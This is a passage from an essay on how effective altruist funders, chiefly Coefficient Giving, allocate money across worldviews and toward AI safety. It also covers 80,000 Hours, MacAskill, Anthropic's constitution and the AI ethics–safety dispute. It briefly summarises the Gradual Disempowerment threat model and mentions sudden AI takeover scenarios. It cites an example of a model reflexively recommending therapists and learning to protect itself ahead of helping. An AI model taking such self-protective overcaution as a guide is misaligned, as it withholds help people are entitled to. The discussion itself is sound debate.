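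Karnofsky's first reply was that money achieves less as a field fills up. He guessed that ten times as much money for a cause like farm animals or AI would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one share of the budget does 5 units of good under the best of them and 1 unit under each of the others. Then:

everything on the best: 2 × 5 = 10

one share for each: 5 + 9 × 1 = 14

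But if the best did 10,000 units, giving it all the money would achieve 20,000, while spreading the money would achieve only 10,009. Karnofsky conceded that the argument for spreading money works only when the worldviews are roughly similar in value, so it doesn't apply if someone takes the figures for hens, or for 10²⁴ future people, at face value.

Karnofsky's second argument was closer to Rawls. He imagined people with different values reaching an agreement before any of them knew who would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with a fortune would spend some of it on what the others cared about most. Karnofsky guessed that the rich person would achieve about half as much by her own standards, while the others would gain enormously by theirs.

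Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, still follows this policy. Its *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews, which favour global health, preventing catastrophes, scientific progress and animals. It gives as the most compelling reason for dividing the money that the worldviews' values can't be measured on a common scale, whereas Karnofsky had raised this mostly as a difficulty for his calculation. Coefficient says that even the value of saving a human life can't serve as a common unit, because people disagree about what kind of thing matters as well as how much. It accepts that it will therefore not do the most good by any single standard.

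Dividing the budget among worldviews is a large concession to critics who object to ranking everything on one scale, though Coefficient presents it as a response to its own uncertainty, and any influence from the critics is only inferred. Under this policy, no estimate of the future population, however large, can justify moving the whole budget away from bed nets. But staff still compare figures within each worldview, and Coefficient chooses which worldviews to recognise. It gives no share to the view that rich countries owe poor ones compensation.

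### Where the money goes

Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than half, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The latest figures for its main causes come from several of its announcements:

| Cause | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security, including building up the field | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
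| Global health and farm animals | over $400 million together | $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations alone |

The first two rows are from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In the last row, the 2025 figure is from Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), and the 2026 figure is from Reid. The amounts are commitments, and Coefficient pays some grants over two or three years, so they don't add up to what it will spend in 2026.

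In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. But it told readers of the EA Forum that the biggest grant it had ever announced was $276 million, shared with GiveWell, for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It has also promised $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. This malaria funding is evidence against the criticism that effective altruists have given up on the global poor.

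But the increase in health spending may not last. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) calls it "a temporary surge", meant partly to prepare for a large increase in donations. Much of that money would come from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that the two companies' share sales could create $370 billion in charitable assets. Funding for bed nets would then depend on the success of the companies whose products worry safety researchers. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

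Coefficient explains its spending on AI by how fast the technology is progressing. Berger, who joined to work on global health, writes that he was at first sceptical of his colleagues' concern about AI, and that each year he half expected progress to slow down, but it didn't. The head of its AI and biosecurity grants expects that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Their case does not depend on there being 10²⁴ future people. Scott Alexander recommended much the same argument, but they seem to have reached it by watching AI improve.

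### New directions in 2025 and 2026

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made a bigger change for the same reason. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, because such systems might be only a few years away. The announcement didn't present the change as a response to critics, and the change went against what many of them wanted. Students looking for advice on careers in global health could still read the old articles but would find fewer new ones.

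In *Better Futures*, an essay series published with Forethought in August 2025, MacAskill moved in a direction critics might prefer, arguing that longtermists should work on making the future good as well as on ensuring humanity survives. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10% of what it could, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. The result depends on the 10% figure, which nobody can measure, so critics who object to invented numbers will still object.

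Eric Schliesser and others had told longtermists to think about institutions and values, as this work does. Their criticism may have influenced it, but this is only an inference. MacAskill had already written in his 2022 reply to Alexander that a large share of the future's expected value would be lost if people made AI safe and then used it to lock in bad values.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and four others, is mainly about people's say over their own future. Governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies have needed people as employees and customers. If AI does this work more cheaply, those in charge will have less reason to care what people want. In a state that got nearly all its revenue from a few automated companies, citizens might still vote, but going on strike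 would not disrupt anything.

No AI in this account has to seek power, so Thorstad's objection doesn't apply. Each step could also look sensible to the person taking it, such as a manager who replaces one department to keep up with a rival. Social scientists have long written about power in this way, and critics had complained that AI safety researchers didn't. Kulveit and his colleagues contrast their account with the sudden takeovers that others in the field describe, and don't present it as a reply to humanistic critics, so the critics' influence on it is again a guess.

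Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its AI to think and behave. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping anyone make weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. Otherwise, the company prefers good values and judgement to rules and decision procedures, and it wants Claude to take moral intuitions seriously even when no theory justifies them. A reader of Alice Crary or Bernard Williams would like much of this approach. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Coefficient until 2025, was one of the constitution's main writers.

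Anthropic gives a more practical reason for teaching a model judgement. Rules can't cover every situation, and training a model to follow a rule where it helps nobody may teach it a worse general lesson. A model that always recommends a therapist, even to someone who only wants to talk about a bad day, may learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. The constitution came out eight months before the press attacks of September 2026 and ten months before Connor Williams called for humanists to lead, so neither can have prompted it. Joseph Weizenbaum would have objected, since he wanted people to keep judgement for themselves and Anthropic is trying to teach it to a machine.

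### Who decides?

These changes don't separate the study of extinction from any particular idea of utopia or let a much wider public take part in judging risks, as Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had asked in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Cremer and Kemp argued that the study of existential risk rested on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, views that few people share. In their account, a small group with these views was deciding which dangers matter to everyone and which futures are worth protecting. They wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators over the paper, partly because of fears that effective altruist funders would stop supporting them and their institutions.

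Coefficient has since moved towards quicker decisions by fewer people. A typical grant in its AI and biosecurity work now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. If AI is moving as fast as Coefficient thinks, a year of public consultation could make a grant too late to be useful, but a decision by two people still leaves out almost all of the public.

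In his interview with Smith, Berger defends this kind of giving as the right way to pay for things that have a strong ethical case but would never win a majority, such as health care for foreigners or the welfare of farm animals. AI safety is a good example, because hardly anyone would have voted to fund it in 2015. His argument is convincing for bed nets and research, which don't restrict anybody. It is less convincing for attempts to influence AI policy in Washington, which Coefficient also funds, because laws bind the majority even if it was never consulted.

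Smith also asked Berger about a common criticism, that Silicon Valley's rationalist donors neglect American democracy even though it made their wealth possible. Berger answered that Coefficient does spend on the United States but doesn't spend more because the cause is less neglected than others, which is the usual effective altruist reasoning. Amia Srinivasan would reply that nobody knows what effect an additional dollar has on a democracy.

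### Present and future harms of AI

The quarrel over who sets priorities has been most bitter among people who worry about AI. In March 2023, an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures asked companies to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. Researchers who study the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans, objected that the letter drew attention away from that harm. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collected complaints from both sides in *Views on AI aren't binary*. People in AI ethics said that a narrow, privileged group had captured the debate and dismissed their subjects as "pet issues". People in AI safety said that the ethics side answered them with insults, and that fixing biased software while ignoring extinction was like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

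Bristow and colleagues suggest that the dispute is partly about facts. One side believes people will eventually be able to build AI they can't control, while the other thinks the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Their values differ too. Safety researchers tend to want to protect the greatest number of people, including future people, while ethics researchers prioritize those who are already badly off. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are misleading, because discrimination will persist for a long time and dangerous AI may arrive within ten years. The two sides also support many of the same policies, and many people belong to neither.

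Häggström (2024) points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that concern about AI safety could draw money and attention away from AI ethics or bring it more of both, since alarm about extinction might make people more interested in every problem with AI. He cites two early studies. One found that attention and funding for AI ethics rose considerably in 2023 after the open letters about extinction, though ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also drawn public attention to AI. The other, an experiment, found that people who had first read about AI safety were more supportive of dealing with AI's present harms. Häggström, who says he mostly sympathizes with AI safety, adds that nearly all the demands for the other side to be quiet come from the AI ethics side.

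Safety researchers have less reason to worry, however, when they have more money. In June 2026 Coefficient invited proposals on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) put the budget at $10 million to $30 million. Even the upper figure is only about 3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety that year.
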